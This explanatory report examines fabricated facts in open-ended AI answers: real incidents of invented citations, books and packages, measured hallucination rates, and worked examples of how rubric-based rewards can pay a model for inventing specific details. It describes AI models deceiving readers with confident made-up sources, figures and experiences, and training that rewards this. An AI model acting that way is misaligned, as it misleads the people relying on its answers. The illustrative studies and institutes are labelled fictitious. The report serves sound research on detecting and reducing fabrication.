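# Fabricated facts in open-ended AI answers: why helpfulness scores miss them and how to add factuality checks

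## What is a fabricated fact, and how are open-ended answers scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers to almost any question. Some of those answers contain facts that the model made up, such as a study nobody ran, a quotation, a date or a dose. Researchers usually call this *hallucination*, a loose term that covers several kinds of error. Made-up facts are especially hard to check for in *open-ended answers*, which are free-form replies of several sentences, such as explanations or advice. These have no single correct text to compare them with, unlike answers to multiple-choice questions, so developers score them for general qualities such as helpfulness, completeness and clarity, and then train models to raise the score.

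Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. A short answer correctly explains that the starch in bread slowly recrystallises after baking, that this happens faster at refrigerator temperature than at room temperature, and that freezing nearly stops it. A long answer gives the same explanation and adds that Halvorsen and Pruitt, in a 2014 study of 312 loaves, found that refrigerated bread went stale 6.2 times as fast. That study does not exist and was invented for this example.

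### Claims and fabricated facts

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. The short answer makes three claims, about recrystallisation, refrigeration and freezing. The long answer makes the same three and at least three more: that Halvorsen and Pruitt published such a study in 2014, that it covered 312 loaves, and that the refrigerated ones went stale 6.2 times as fast. Researchers who measure factuality usually check individual claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) splits long answers into small claims and checks each one against retrieved documents. Counted this way, the long answer has six claims and evidence supports three of them, so its factual precision is one half.

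A *fabricated fact* is a specific claim that a model presents as true although nothing in its training data, the user's question or any document it looked up supports the claim. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They compare this to a student bluffing in a written exam, and trace part of it to the statistics of training. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work out one from others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should therefore expect a freshly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

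"Presents as true" means that the reader gets no warning. In the tests in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would often have been misled.

This definition is narrower than most uses of "hallucination", a word researchers disagree about. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also cites an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

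### What fabrication is not

The US Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication in scientific research as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and it excludes honest error. Its guidance adds that apparent misconduct may turn out to be an honest error (Office of Research Integrity, 2025). Whether a scientist fabricated data depends largely on intent. Nobody can settle what a language model intended, so this report's definition depends on whether the claim had a basis.

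*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two answers. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has hosted them since. The answer is false, but the training data supported it, so it is the closest a model comes to an honest mistake. The second answer describes the unique collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Nothing in the model's training data supported that description.

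Failures of recall are harder to classify. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an answer that names BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as three pre-trained language models, though TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. It classes this error as a contradiction of established fact and reserves "fact fabrication" for unverifiable content, whether that content concerns an invented entity or makes an invented claim about a real one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction. A textbook can refute the TF-IDF error but not the claim that Halvorsen and Pruitt measured bread. The distinction doesn't settle every case, because an invented dose may contradict a textbook and still be a fabricated fact under the definition used here.

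Kim and colleagues propose a test for whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. They ask the same question in about ten different wordings and check whether any of them produces the correct answer. If one does, the model had usable knowledge and misapplied it, an error they call a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never admits doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The test needs a known correct answer, so it works better for questions about birthdays than for open-ended answers, which can include items like the Halvorsen and Pruitt study that have no correct version to recover.

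An omission differs from a fabricated fact, because an answer that leaves out a needed warning may contain no false claims. Both are often called hallucinations. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical hallucinations into thirteen types, including evidence fabrication, wrong doses, omission, overconfidence and sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily. A figure for "hallucinations" in medical answers may therefore include many errors other than fabricated facts.

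Requested fiction does not count as fabrication either. If a user asks for a short story about two bakers who measure 312 loaves, the loaves are part of the story. Xu and colleagues exclude creative fiction for this reason. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes imagination from fabrication by truth, authorization and the purpose of the task, even when the same process generates both.

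Finally, an answer can contradict a document that the user supplied. In an example from Bang and colleagues, the document gives a false location for the 2024 Olympics, and the user asks what the document states. The model answers Paris, which is the real location but not the one in the document. A checker can find such errors by comparing the answer with the document, which is easier than checking a claim against everything known.

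### Two hard cases

Suppose a model with no information about someone's birthday names a date, and the date happens to be right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "procedural" hallucination, because the answer is correct only by coincidence and the next one will be no more reliable. Kim and colleagues would not count it, because they define a hallucination as a confident *incorrect* answer. This report follows Li and colleagues and treats the date as fabricated, because the model had no basis for it.

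Measurement, however, follows Kim and colleagues' view by default, because a checker who compares the finished claim with the evidence passes any claim that matches. Published fabrication rates therefore leave out lucky guesses, which may be common. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that don't give enough detail to identify their subject. Models that answered anyway had to assume a subject, and they were wrong 52.0% of the time, so nearly half their answers were right. Some of those right answers must reflect a sensible default rather than pure luck, but only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

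The other hard case is a true claim with an invented source. Farrow and colleagues took an answer about hair transplant surgery that gave a correct graft-survival figure, and had a model attribute the figure to a made-up 2023 registry analysis of more than 15,000 cases. Two reviewers judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. One, a physiotherapist, thought it could not, because the answer already explained the risks and benefits well enough. The other, a doctor, thought it could, because a patient may consent more readily to a treatment that seems to have evidence behind it.

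The two reviewers disagreed about harm, but neither disputed that the citation was fabricated. Splitting the sentence into two claims removes most of the difficulty. The survival figure is true, but the claim that a registry analysis reported it is a fabricated fact. Splitting the sentence doesn't settle the disagreement about harm, which was typical. Reviewers agreed with each other on only 22.2% of the fabricated-evidence pairs, compared with 100% of the wrong-dose pairs. These percentages are rough because there were only nine pairs of each type, but the gap is wide.

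### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest method is *human preference*. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. For the bread question, the vote records whether the rater preferred the long answer or the short one, but not why.

Training requires many such comparisons, so developers use the votes they have to train a second model, a *reward model*, which reads an answer and returns a number predicting how much raters would like it. The reward model learns what raters value only from their votes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and to pick up the raters' biases.

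An *AI judge* is a language model that scores another model's answer by following written instructions. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists "grader" and "verifier" among the other names for it. The judge can return a score, a yes or no, or a choice between answers. In the simplest set-up Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge received the question, the answer and a request to rate overall quality from 1 to 10, with no mention of accuracy. Gu and colleagues quote a longer instruction that mentions accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance and level of detail, but it still asks for one overall score.

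A developer can also give the judge a *reference answer*, a trusted answer written by an expert or a stronger model, for comparison. This helps the judge assess claims that the reference covers. A reference for the bread question would resemble the short answer, so the judge would still have to decide how to treat a study that the reference does not mention.

The fourth method is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria against which a person or, more often, an AI judge scores the answer. The idea comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities separately, from atomic ones, which use only yes-or-no questions. One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues covers how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Using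 the right formula has a weight of 5, as does recommending about 150 milliequivalents, while explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4.

The rubric evaluation software in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sends the judge each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one point does not influence the verdict on the next. It also lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Criteria can reward an answer for containing something or for avoiding something, and that choice matters a great deal for invented details.

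### Generic and question-specific criteria

A *generic criterion* applies unchanged to every question, while a *question-specific criterion* applies to only one. For a question about the cause of type 1 diabetes, Farrow and colleagues give the generic criterion that the answer is factually correct and the question-specific criterion that it identifies an autoimmune attack on the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas.

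The judge must know what causes type 1 diabetes, or look it up, to apply the generic version. The specific version states the fact, so the judge only has to find it in the answer. A specific criterion for the bread question might be "states that starch recrystallises faster at refrigerator temperature". Both answers meet this criterion, and it does not check the claim about the 312 loaves.

Generic lists take little work because someone writes them only once. Gunjal and colleagues' list has four items, which cover correctness, completeness, concision and practical helpfulness. Farrow and colleagues wrote twelve, two of which conflict when a model invents things. One is that a recommendation should name the medical guideline it follows, where relevant. The other is that an answer should not include figures and details that the evidence does not support. An invented guideline satisfies the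 first unless the judge notices that it is invented.

Specific criteria take more work to write. It took 262 physicians to produce HealthBench, a widely used medical test set of about 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. Some rubrics fall between general and specific. Farrow and colleagues tested OpenRubrics, a rubric-writing model that is given each question but instructed to write universal principles, so its criteria are fairly general.

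### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), a scorer gives each one a rating, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the higher-rated answers. The algorithm has no other information about quality, so if the scorer regularly gives an extra point for a cited study without checking that the study exists, the model learns to cite studies. Kalai and colleagues describe the same effect in ordinary tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

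## What do fabricated but convincing answers look like?

Invented studies like the one about bread have reached court papers, newspapers, government reports and the reference lists of scientific articles. Fabrications fall roughly into five kinds, according to what the model makes up: a source or quotation; a figure; a work, product or person; an action or experience; or an answer to a question that has none. Each kind helps an answer meet a different generic criterion, and one sentence may contain several kinds. In most real cases, someone pasted a model's output into a document and the original exchange was never made public, so the evidence that a model was responsible ranges from an admission to a strong suspicion.

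### Invented sources and quotations

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on automated penalties in the country's welfare system, which the consultancy Deloitte had written for 440,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte quoted a "Justice Davis" as ruling in the federal court case *Amato* that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". A journalist checked the court's order and found that the judge's name is Davies and that the order contains no such sentence, according to an official's email that the department later released. A grader using a rubric that rewards authority would credit the quotation, since a court ruling is about the best source a legal claim can have.

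The false references were mixed in with real ones. When DEWR checked the footnotes one by one, it marked most of the first forty or so as accurate. It could not find a 2003 journal article credited to Peter Whiteford, and elsewhere the report swapped the first names of two real accounting scholars. The corrected report disclosed that its writers had used an OpenAI model, but Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated the errors, according to Newsday (2025). In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) blamed a failure of review and did not mention AI.

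Prosecutors in England have relied on invented court decisions. In October 2026 the High Court ruled on the prosecution of a boy over an offence allegedly committed when he was 11. The senior prosecutor who decided to continue the case had referred three times in her written record to a nonexistent 2024 decision, *R v J*, with the reference EWCA Crim 3529. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) reports that she later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but dismissed the boy's challenge because they found nothing wrong with the legal principles she had drawn from the fictitious case. As with the graft-survival figure in the hair transplant answer, the content could be sound even though the source was invented. The court did not establish where *R v J* came from. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor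 Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Guardian understands it came from an AI response to an internet search.

In an extradition appeal earlier in 2026, the same prosecution service cited two invented decisions to show that courts still followed a 2008 House of Lords ruling, according to the Law Gazette. A junior barrister then repeated them in a second document, and nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed (Legal Futures, *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*). The service later told the court that the false citations were "likely to have originated from the use of artificial intelligence" (Legal Cheek, 2026).

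Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about such filings. One early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer relied on ten decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The list held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Some of that growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder.

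Invented citations in research papers often pair a real author with a title that nobody published, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

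However, automatic checks can overcount fabricated citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier finding by the same authors that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to a real work. When software extracts references from PDF files, it can drop a space and make a real identifier look fake, or mistake a fragment of a table for a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

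### Invented figures

Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the order for its quotation from Justice Davies, but the order has no such paragraphs. It cited paragraph 30 for another quotation that is in paragraph 9. In three places, it also gave *Amato* the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

These numbers are locations rather than statistics, but they meet the specificity criterion in the same way as the "6.2 times as fast" in the bread answer. They are easier to expose, because anyone can open the order and count the paragraphs. There is no document to open for the 312 loaves or for an invented drug dose, and the invented dose can also injure somebody.

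### Invented works, products and people

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which exist. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* describes two of the fakes. *Tidewater Dreams* was supposedly Isabel Allende's "first climate fiction novel". *The Rainmakers*, credited to Percival Everett, was set in a near-future American West where artificial rain had become a luxury. Both novelists are real, and both plots are plausible. The list's writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted to Fortune (2025) and on Facebook that he had used AI and not checked the output.

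A list of 15 books looks complete whether or not the books exist, so the invented titles help the answer meet the completeness criterion. If the model had included only the titles it had a basis for, the list would have been short.

A model may tell a user to install a software package, which is ready-made code that a program loads by name, even though the package does not exist. An attacker who guesses the name can publish malicious code under it. Invented people can also appear as authors. Sports Illustrated credited product reviews to nonexistent writers in 2023, according to Fortune.

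### Invented actions and experiences

A model can also claim to have done something, such as running a piece of code, testing a recipe or visiting a hotel. Similarly, the Deloitte report for DEWR, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists a review of academic literature among its methods. The first example in the footnote is *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* by Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford is a real professor of public law, but she wrote no such book, so nobody can have reviewed it. Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who exposed the errors, suggested to the Associated Press that AI had hallucinated the book.

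The corrected version that DEWR published still lists the literature review among its methods, and the footnote now begins with a real article by Terry Carney that previously came second. Deloitte's staff may well have read that article and others, but the original footnote falsely implied that they had also read Crawford's book.

An invented literature review makes work look thorough, while an invented personal experience in a chatbot's answer more often adds warmth. For example, a chatbot might recommend a campsite and say that it enjoyed the view.

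### Firm answers to questions without one

Some questions assume something false, and others have no known answer. The question about Storyhouse assumed that a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore was real. The answer described the novels there and so met the criterion of directness, while a reply that no such shop seems to exist might appear to fail it.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests how often models make up answers using RIKER, a set of questions about documents from a simulated world. Some questions are about entities that don't exist, so the correct response is that they can't be found. With about 128,000 tokens of text to search, roughly the length of a novel, the small model Granite-4-Tiny made up an answer to these questions 96.3% of the time. The larger Qwen3-Next-80B did so 9.6% of the time at that length, but 40.9% of the time with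 a quarter as much text. Most of the other models made up answers more often as the text grew longer.

### How often do current models fabricate?

The measured rate of invented software packages depends heavily on whether it is counted per package or per answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted invented packages in nearly 40,000 coding answers from each of five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate per package, making up 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 5.02%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 fell in between. The lowest rate has hardly changed since an earlier study, in which the best model of 2024 made up 3.59%. Counted per answer, however, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

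Rates are much higher for long explanations when a single invented detail counts against the whole answer. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) asked a range of models 15 free-form questions about code and graded the answers with rubrics that deduct more for an invented detail than for an omission. On average, the models hallucinated on 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 hallucinated least, on 6 of the 15 questions, while OpenAI's o3, one of the best performers overall, hallucinated on 10. The models with the next fewest hallucinations after Grok 4 scored lower overall, mostly because they left things out.

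These results are closer than they look. If each claim has an independent 4% chance of being made up, an answer with 20 claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one made-up claim. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Three models sit a Polish law exam

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller open model trained mainly on Polish. The exam has 50 single-choice questions and a written part in which candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. The team ran the models after the human candidates had finished, without knowing the questions in advance, and submitted the models' first answers. Unlike the human candidates, the models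 could search a database of legal commentary and past rulings.

GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the single-choice questions and Bielik scored 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right. In the written case, a public buyer had rejected a bidder's offer because a document was incomplete. Under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, the buyer should have asked for the missing part, so the bidder should have won.

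The exam's official jury marked the three judgments. Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to mark the same texts, giving it marking criteria and a twelve-point answer key that named the relevant articles.

| Model | Legal provisions, jury (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, jury (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
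| Bielik | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The jury scored all three models below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o scored them well above it. The jury found that the models had applied real provisions to the wrong points and cited others that do not exist, including an Article 514(4) of the procurement law. GPT-4.1 had also "invented a problem not present in the case". Yet the jury gave both GPT-4.1 and Claude a 7 out of 10 for language, and its members admitted that the judgments had looked legally valid at first glance.

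GPT-4o noticed that Bielik had relied on Article 107(3) instead of 107(2), but it called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points, even though the case depended on that distinction. It described the provisions Claude cited as "correctly referenced", although the jury had found nonexistent articles among them. The answer key could not have helped much in catching those, because it listed only the articles that belonged in a judgment.

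The researchers' own software introduced some of the fabrications. If the case description suggested that the bidder had missed a formal requirement, the software generally added a statement that the bidder had been asked to correct this and had done so in time, even if the description didn't mention it. This invented step makes a judgment look complete. An instruction also required the model to always enter a starting date for the appeal deadline, which left it no way to report that the date was missing.

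Three judgments on a single case are a small sample, and the jury knew that AI had written them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the panel should have had one member or three. The zeros reflect misused articles as well as invented ones, and Karp and colleagues saw no widespread fabrication of facts. But the jury's prejudice could not explain why GPT-4o gave all three texts the same score of 28 for law, or why it scored Bielik's judgment, which the jury found barely intelligible, within five points of the best.

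### One answer, marked twice

Suppose someone asks how to keep apple slices white in a lunchbox and how long they will last. This table shows an invented five-line answer, with invented marks from two markers. The first marker gives a point for each line that adds something helpful, without checking facts, and the second gives a point for each line that is true.

| Line of the answer | Helpfulness | Truth |
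|---|---|---|
| "Cutting an apple exposes the flesh to oxygen, and an enzyme there turns it brown." | 1, explains the cause | 1, true |
| "Dip the slices in water with a little lemon juice to slow this down." | 1, gives practical advice | 1, true |
| "A 2019 study at the Lowmere Fruit Institute recommends one part juice to eleven parts water." | 1, specific and authoritative | 0, no such institute or study |
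| "Your slices will then stay white for nine and a half hours." | 1, answers directly | 0, no single figure exists, since the time varies with the apple and the temperature |
| "I packed some for a school trip last week, and they came home as white as they left!" | 1, warm | 0, the model packed nothing |

The answer scores five out of five for helpfulness and two out of five for truth. Removing its last three lines would make it entirely true but lower its helpfulness score to two.

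## Why can an invented detail raise a helpfulness score?

The marker who gave the apple answer five out of five had no criterion for accuracy. Real rubrics often include one, but an invented detail can still raise the score if it gains more points on other criteria than it loses for being false.

### The rubric score

For each criterion, the judge decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, as a share of the total weight:

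score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Developers who train models on rubrics most often use a weighted sum like this, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, such as failing to give the user accurate information. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the size of that weight to the score when the judge does not find the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts it when the judge finds the fault. Either way, a fault lowers the score only by the size of its weight, so an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting several easy criteria.

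### A ten-point example

Suppose someone asks why a wooden drawer sticks in summer, how to fix it, and which wax has done best in tests. One model explains that wood swells in humid air, suggests rubbing a candle along the runners, and says it knows of no tests. Another gives the same explanation and advice, then adds that the Ashdown Cabinet Workshop tested 50 drawers in 2017 and that beeswax kept 41 of them from sticking for a year. The workshop, the test and the rubric below are fictitious.

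| Criterion | Weight | Honest answer | Invented test, judge notices | Invented test, judge does not notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Covers all parts | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives specific examples | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Is clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is factually correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **9** | **10** |

The answer with the invented test scores higher even when the judge recognizes that the test is false, because it loses at most one point for the invention while the honest answer loses five for its gaps.

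A judge that notices the invention could also refuse it credit for coverage and examples, but the judge's instructions may favor giving it. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the judge gives each criterion separate scores for satisfaction, coverage and support, and according to its prompt, an incorrect value "may provide coverage" while failing on the other two. The split makes sense there because the support score records the falsehood. The judge also gives the whole answer a support score, which unsupported claims lower even if no criterion mentions them. If a rubric scores only coverage, no other score offsets the credit. Sending the judge each criterion in a separate request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software does, may also make the judge less likely to refuse the credit, because it can mark coverage without considering whether the test took place.

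*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much a real rubric rewards specific details. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in various ways and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer moved the reward by about one point, so only the 7.3-point increase is clearly larger than noise. The added items were not necessarily false, so the experiment measured the reward for being specific, not for inventing things.

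The paper's explanation is that the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, even though the reminder takes almost no clinical reasoning. The same applies to the drawer question, where a real test of waxes and an invented one both earn two points for specific examples, even though a model can cite a real test only if it has come across one.

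### When does inventing pay?

Suppose an invented detail gains g points, the judge catches it with probability q, and it then costs w points. On average, the detail changes the score by g − qw, so inventing it pays whenever

g > q × w

In the drawer example, g is 5 and w is 1, so inventing the test raises the score even if the judge always detects it. If the judge detects 30% of inventions, w must exceed 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 16.7, for inventing to lower the score on average. The other four criteria have a combined weight of 9, so accuracy would need about 65% of the rubric's total weight.

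| Share of inventions the judge catches | Weight that accuracy must exceed | Share of the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 10 | 53% |
| 30% | 16.7 | 65% |
| 10% | 50 | 85% |

These detection rates are illustrative, and the next section gives measured ones. If invented details raise the score on average, training will tend to make them more common, even if the model doesn't calculate anything or intend to deceive.

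False alarms raise the necessary weight further. If the judge wrongly marks an honest answer as inaccurate with probability f, honest answers lose fw points on average, and inventing a detail scores higher on average whenever g exceeds (q − f) × w. In the drawer example, a judge that catches 30% of inventions but also fails 10% of honest answers would need an accuracy weight above 25.

A single yes-or-no criterion for accuracy also deducts the same number of points whether an answer contains one invention or ten, so an answer can gain from several inventions even when it would lose from one. Suppose each invented detail gains one point, accuracy has a weight of 6, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of catching each invention. One invention then lowers the score by 0.8 points on average. Six inventions gain six points, and the judge catches at least one of them 88% of the time, for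 an average deduction of about 5.3 points and a net gain of about 0.7.

### Rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains

A *presence-based criterion*, such as "gives specific examples", requires an answer to contain something, while an *absence-based criterion*, such as "contains no false statements", requires it to be free of something. "Is factually correct" is absence-based despite its positive wording, because a single false claim is enough to fail it.

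A rubric writer can list the wanted content in advance because a good answer needs to include only a limited number of things. For the bread question, these are the three claims in the short answer. There are far more possible falsehoods. Even for a birthday, Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong dates for every right one, so a rubric writer would need 364 criteria to rule out each wrong date by name.

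A question about someone's birthday has a fixed number of wrong answers, but a model could invent countless studies of bread. A rubric writer can anticipate a common misconception, such as the belief that a refrigerator keeps bread fresh, and add a criterion against it. The writer wouldn't think to add "does not cite Halvorsen and Pruitt's study of 312 loaves", because there is no way to predict that a model will invent that study.

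The usual solution is a general criterion against false statements, which covers any invented detail but leaves the judge to find it. If the judge misses one, the answer keeps points it did not deserve, whereas missing an example that another criterion rewards makes the score too low.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much weight rubrics give to each kind of criterion. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 questions from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics written by language models. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria held 8.6%. The rest was unclassified. The split was less lopsided in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

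The absence-based figures overstate the weight given to truth, because they also count bans on unwanted content that may be true. The drawer rubric, with one point in ten for accuracy, therefore gives truth at least as much weight as the average RubricHub rubric does. HealthBench gives absence-based criteria more weight, at 22.5%, but probably still not enough to deter inventions that the judge often misses. Even if all 22.5% belonged to a single accuracy criterion, and the judge caught 30% of inventions, an invention would raise the expected score if it gained more than 6.75 points out of 100 on the other criteria.

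*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rubric score as a measure of *recall*, meaning how much of the wanted content an answer contains. Such a score does not penalise false or unnecessary content unless a criterion covers that failure. Consistent with this, Farrow and colleagues observed that medically relevant hallucinations can leave a rubric score unchanged. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on recall may also explain why their models became more complete but less accurate during training, though they stress that their evidence is correlational.

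### How this differs from guessing in an exam

Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that all-or-nothing marking rewards guessing. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one guess has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so it is never the best response. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

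*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* presented the argument in *Nature* in 2026 and showed its practical effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

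o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave wrong answers nearly four times as often as the other model. If each wrong answer loses a point, the other model ranks first by a wide margin.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. But with a one-point penalty for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three models' scores rose too.

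Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, then guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t. A penalty of three points, for example, sets the threshold at 75%. They acknowledge in their *Nature* paper that real users rarely state such a threshold.

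Open-ended answers give a stronger incentive to invent things than exam answers do. A wrong guess on an exam earns no points, so guessing helps only because the guess might be right. The drawer rubric gives the wax test five points even though it is certainly false.

Penalties are also weaker without an answer key. Suppose a correct claim earns one point and a wrong claim loses three, but the judge catches only 30% of wrong claims and gives the rest full credit. A wrong claim then loses only 0.2 points on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3). The penalty would deter any guess with less than a 75% chance of being right if the judge caught every error, but here it deters only those below about 17%.

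Another difference is that an open-ended answer can admit ignorance about one detail and still be useful. Kalai and colleagues discuss such answers only briefly. Their theory can treat an answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, but they note that considering how many errors it contains would be more natural.

Of the ten tests Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its AI judges score replies to real chat users from 1 to 10. Replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way get 3 or 4, while "fair" replies with some issues, which can include hallucinations, get 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that "I don't know" may score below an answer with made-up facts, but they didn't measure how judges apply them. The "fair" band also covers replies that lack key information, so an answer that admits a single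 gap might tie with one that fills it with an invented detail.

### Doesn't "helpful" already mean true?

One could object that a false answer is not helpful. Someone who chooses beeswax because of a test that never happened has not been helped, however complete and specific the answer looked. On this view, a judge that scores helpfulness correctly will mark down every invention that matters, and a separate accuracy criterion is mostly redundant. Many scoring instructions also name accuracy, including the ones for WildBench and the longer prompt that Gu and colleagues quote.

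A dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia built for training reward models provides good evidence for this view. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943, where 1 would be a perfect match, up from 0.853 in an earlier version of the dataset. The length of an answer had almost no correlation with how helpful people found it (0.08).

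The instructions to raters also favour honesty. An answer that declines because the model has no internet access should rank above one that invents facts. On the correctness scale, an answer with a little missing information and no hallucinations gets a 3, while one with minor hallucinations gets a 2. A rater who followed these instructions and knew the wax test was invented would probably prefer the honest answer about the drawer.

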